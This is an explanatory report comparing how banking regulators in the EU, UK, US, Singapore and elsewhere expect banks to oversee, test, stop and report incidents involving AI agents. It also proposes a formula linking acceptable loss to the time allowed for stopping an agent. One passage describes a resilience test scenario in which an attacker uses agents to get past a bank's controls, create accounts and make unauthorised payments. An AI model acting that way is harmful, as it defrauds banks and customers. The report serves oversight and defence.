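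The FSB draft recognised that banks often can't get enough information from AI suppliers. Suppliers may publish documents about a model's abilities and limits, but these rarely explain how to connect it safely to a bank's systems. In such cases, the draft suggested that banks test the model further, use it for less important tasks or supervise it more closely. If none of these reduces the risk enough, the bank may have to reject the product.

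Some large international banks already read suppliers' release notes to find new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. This takes little effort, but it works only if the supplier mentions the change. A bank can also rerun the same test cases regularly and look for differences in the results.

### The European Union

The EU's most important law for a bank's agents is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Unlike the guidance above, it is binding. It covers banks' information technology in general and has no separate chapter on agents.

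DORA requires banks to limit access to systems and data to what approved work needs. Banks must also design their network connections so that they can "instantaneously" sever or segment them to stop a problem from spreading. This is the closest any of these general rules comes to a time limit for containing an agent. But cutting the payment agent's connection doesn't cancel payments that the payment system has already accepted, so a bank could meet the requirement and still lose the money in those payments.

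The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Banks must also check and reconcile their data as they recover from an incident, so restarting the software is not enough if a compromised agent has changed supplier records. Their contracts with technology suppliers must cover matters such as audits, termination and help with incidents.

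A bank has to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final one a month after that.

It is less clear whether DORA's reporting rules cover mistakes by an agent that has not been compromised. The law defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services. A thief's takeover of the payment agent fits this definition. Sending 1,000 wrong collection demands because of an old data error may not, since nobody has breached a system and the collections agent is working as designed. Customers could suffer serious harm in either case.

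#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. In banking, these include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not detecting financial fraud. An agent that sets individual customers' credit limits would probably count as high-risk, but one that pays suppliers or one that only sends payment reminders probably wouldn't.

The duties for these high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. From then on:

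- people must be able to oversee the system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state;
- the provider must use suitable training and test data, and check it for errors and gaps;
- a bank that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose;
- the bank must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

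The "safe state" requirement is useful for agents because stopping one halfway through a task can cause harm. If an agent has lowered a customer's credit limit but hasn't yet sent the required explanation, a safe stop should leave staff with a record of the unfinished step.

The data requirements are a weaker protection against a false record. A set of 200,000 loan accounts can be relevant and representative even if 1,000 of the balances are wrong. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), addresses this more directly by requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This applies to the borrower's loan record whether a clerk or an agent reads it. But the GDPR doesn't specify how often a bank must compare its records with a second source.

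#### The European Central Bank

Inspectors from the European Central Bank (ECB) examine how well the euro area's largest banks manage technology risk under DORA. The ECB's priorities for 2026–28 include banks' use of AI, particularly their strategy, governance and risk management. The ECB has no detailed rulebook for agents.

In its 2024 guide on risk data, the European Central Bank asks banks for complete, up-to-date lineage down to individual data fields. This lineage would help a bank trace which decisions relied on a faulty balance. But the guide, like the Basel Committee's principles, covers data for managing and reporting risk, so it may not apply to every record a collections agent uses.

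### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) have chosen to apply existing rules to AI instead of writing a separate set.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can hold senior managers accountable as well as the bank, and can penalise them personally if they fail to take reasonable steps in their area of responsibility. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018, because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a manager who relied on a vendor's assurances about a payment agent could face similar questions.

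The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. If a bank knows that its loan records omit unmatched payments, it can foresee that an agent using those records may demand money customers have already paid. The bank would find it hard to blame the agent for those demands.

The PRA's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and they don't exclude AI. The PRA also asks these banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to important decision rules that don't count as models. These rules could include the simple program from the last section that pays every invoice matching the supplier file. US model guidance leaves that program out.

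#### Resilience and incidents

UK banks must identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an *impact tolerance* for each. This is the most disruption the bank considers tolerable, usually expressed as a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

Industry and the authorities have begun to include agents in those scenarios. The FSB describes a library of test scenarios run by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of UK financial firms and public bodies. In one scenario from the library's 2026 edition, an attacker uses agents to get past a bank's controls and create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorised payments. The test is demanding because the false accounts would still work after the bank revoked the original credentials.

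That scenario is about an attacker's agents. A bank would need another scenario in which its own agent acts on false data, every account is genuine, and no security alarm goes off.

Banks already have to tell their regulators about serious incidents. More detailed rules on operational incident reports apply from March 2027.

#### Is the UK approach enough?

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and what senior managers must do by the end of the year. It also wanted AI-specific stress tests.

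General rules have the advantage of covering agents that nobody foresaw. The Consumer Duty, for example, applies whether or not a bank's program counts as AI. But managers can't easily tell in advance what "reasonable steps" are when an agent decides for itself how to do a task. Practical guidance would help them judge this without adding new duties. The most detailed UK rules on stopping software still concern automated trading, where the British version of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel their unexecuted orders.

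### How the requirements compare

The table includes the OCC's framework for US examiners. The FSB column combines the FSB's June draft with its October changes. Most of the reporting deadlines come from separate, older rules on technology or security incidents.

| | OCC | MAS | OSFI | FSB | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding | Supervisory guidelines, from October 2027 | Sound practices linked to existing guidelines | Voluntary | Binding law | Mostly binding rules, not specific to agents |
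| Data controls | Quality and lineage, including AI output | Life-cycle controls, by October 2028 | Recorded origin, approved sources | Accurate, complete and consistent data | Accurate personal data; suitable inputs for high-risk AI | Accurate personal data |
| Human oversight | Depends on the risk | Board accountability first, life-cycle controls later | Approval of high-impact actions | Risk-based triggers for approval | Required for high-risk AI | Accountable senior managers |
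| Ability to stop | Plans to contain and suspend an agent | Further guidance on agents possible after 2027 consultation | Blocked access, isolation, manual fallback | Kill switch, full or gradual | Severable connections; stop procedure for high-risk AI | Kill function for automated trading |
| Testing | Depends on the importance of the use | Life-cycle controls, by October 2028 | Normal, stressed and failure conditions | Before launch and continuing, with simulated attacks | Yearly for important systems | Severe but plausible scenarios |
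| Incident reporting | 36 hours after the bank identifies a notifiable incident | 1 hour after discovery | 24 hours | Information sharing, no deadline | 4 hours after classification, 24 hours after awareness | Prompt notice; detailed rules from March 2027 |

The authorities agree on the main principles: a bank remains responsible for an agent that a supplier built, controls should be stricter for agents that can do more harm, and someone at the bank should have the power to intervene. Those that go into technical detail also recommend limiting agents' access and recording their actions.

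This agreement is partly the result of cooperation. The FSB (2026) lists Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve as chair of the committee behind its report and Ho Hern Shin of MAS as leader of the group working on AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. Similar expectations help a bank that works in several countries, but they aren't independent evidence that the measures work.

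A large international bank could build one set of controls around the strictest requirement in each row, but it would still have to adapt them locally. If it discovers an incident at 9 a.m., it might have to report it in Singapore by 10 a.m., before staff in Europe have decided whether the incident counts as major.

### What the rules leave open

None of these authorities sets a maximum time for stopping a general-purpose agent. They also don't set:

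- the largest share of wrong records an agent may work from, or the greatest age of a balance;
- the value above which a payment needs two approvals;
- how many in-flight actions may still take effect after a stop;
- the evidence a bank needs before it restarts the agent.

Several regulators limit how long a service may be unavailable. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) allows a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. But an agent could pay the wrong people with no downtime, while the payment service appeared to be working normally. At 30 payments a minute and £2,000 each, it could misdirect £14.4 million in four hours.

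Limits on downtime could discourage a bank from stopping a suspicious agent. If the agent is part of a critical system and a precautionary stop interrupts the service for two hours, the bank may have used half of its yearly downtime allowance. A bank with a tested fallback can stop the agent without interrupting the service, so it can more easily act on weak evidence.

There is a good reason not to set one time limit for every agent. Five minutes may be too long for an agent that sends instant payments and needlessly strict for one that sorts mail. A bank can instead decide how much it is prepared to lose and calculate the time from that:

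```
longest time to stop = acceptable loss ÷ (payments per minute × average payment)
```

If the bank accepts a loss of up to £300,000, it has five minutes to stop the agent that makes 30 payments a minute and three hours to stop the slower agent, which pays 400 invoices over an eight-hour day. That time runs from the first wrong payment, not from the alarm, until no more payments can leave the queue.

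A regulator could require each bank to set such a limit and show in a rehearsal that it can meet it. UK banks already do something similar for service outages. This approach would work less well for harms that are hard to price, such as an unjustified loan refusal. For those, the bank could limit the number of customers affected.
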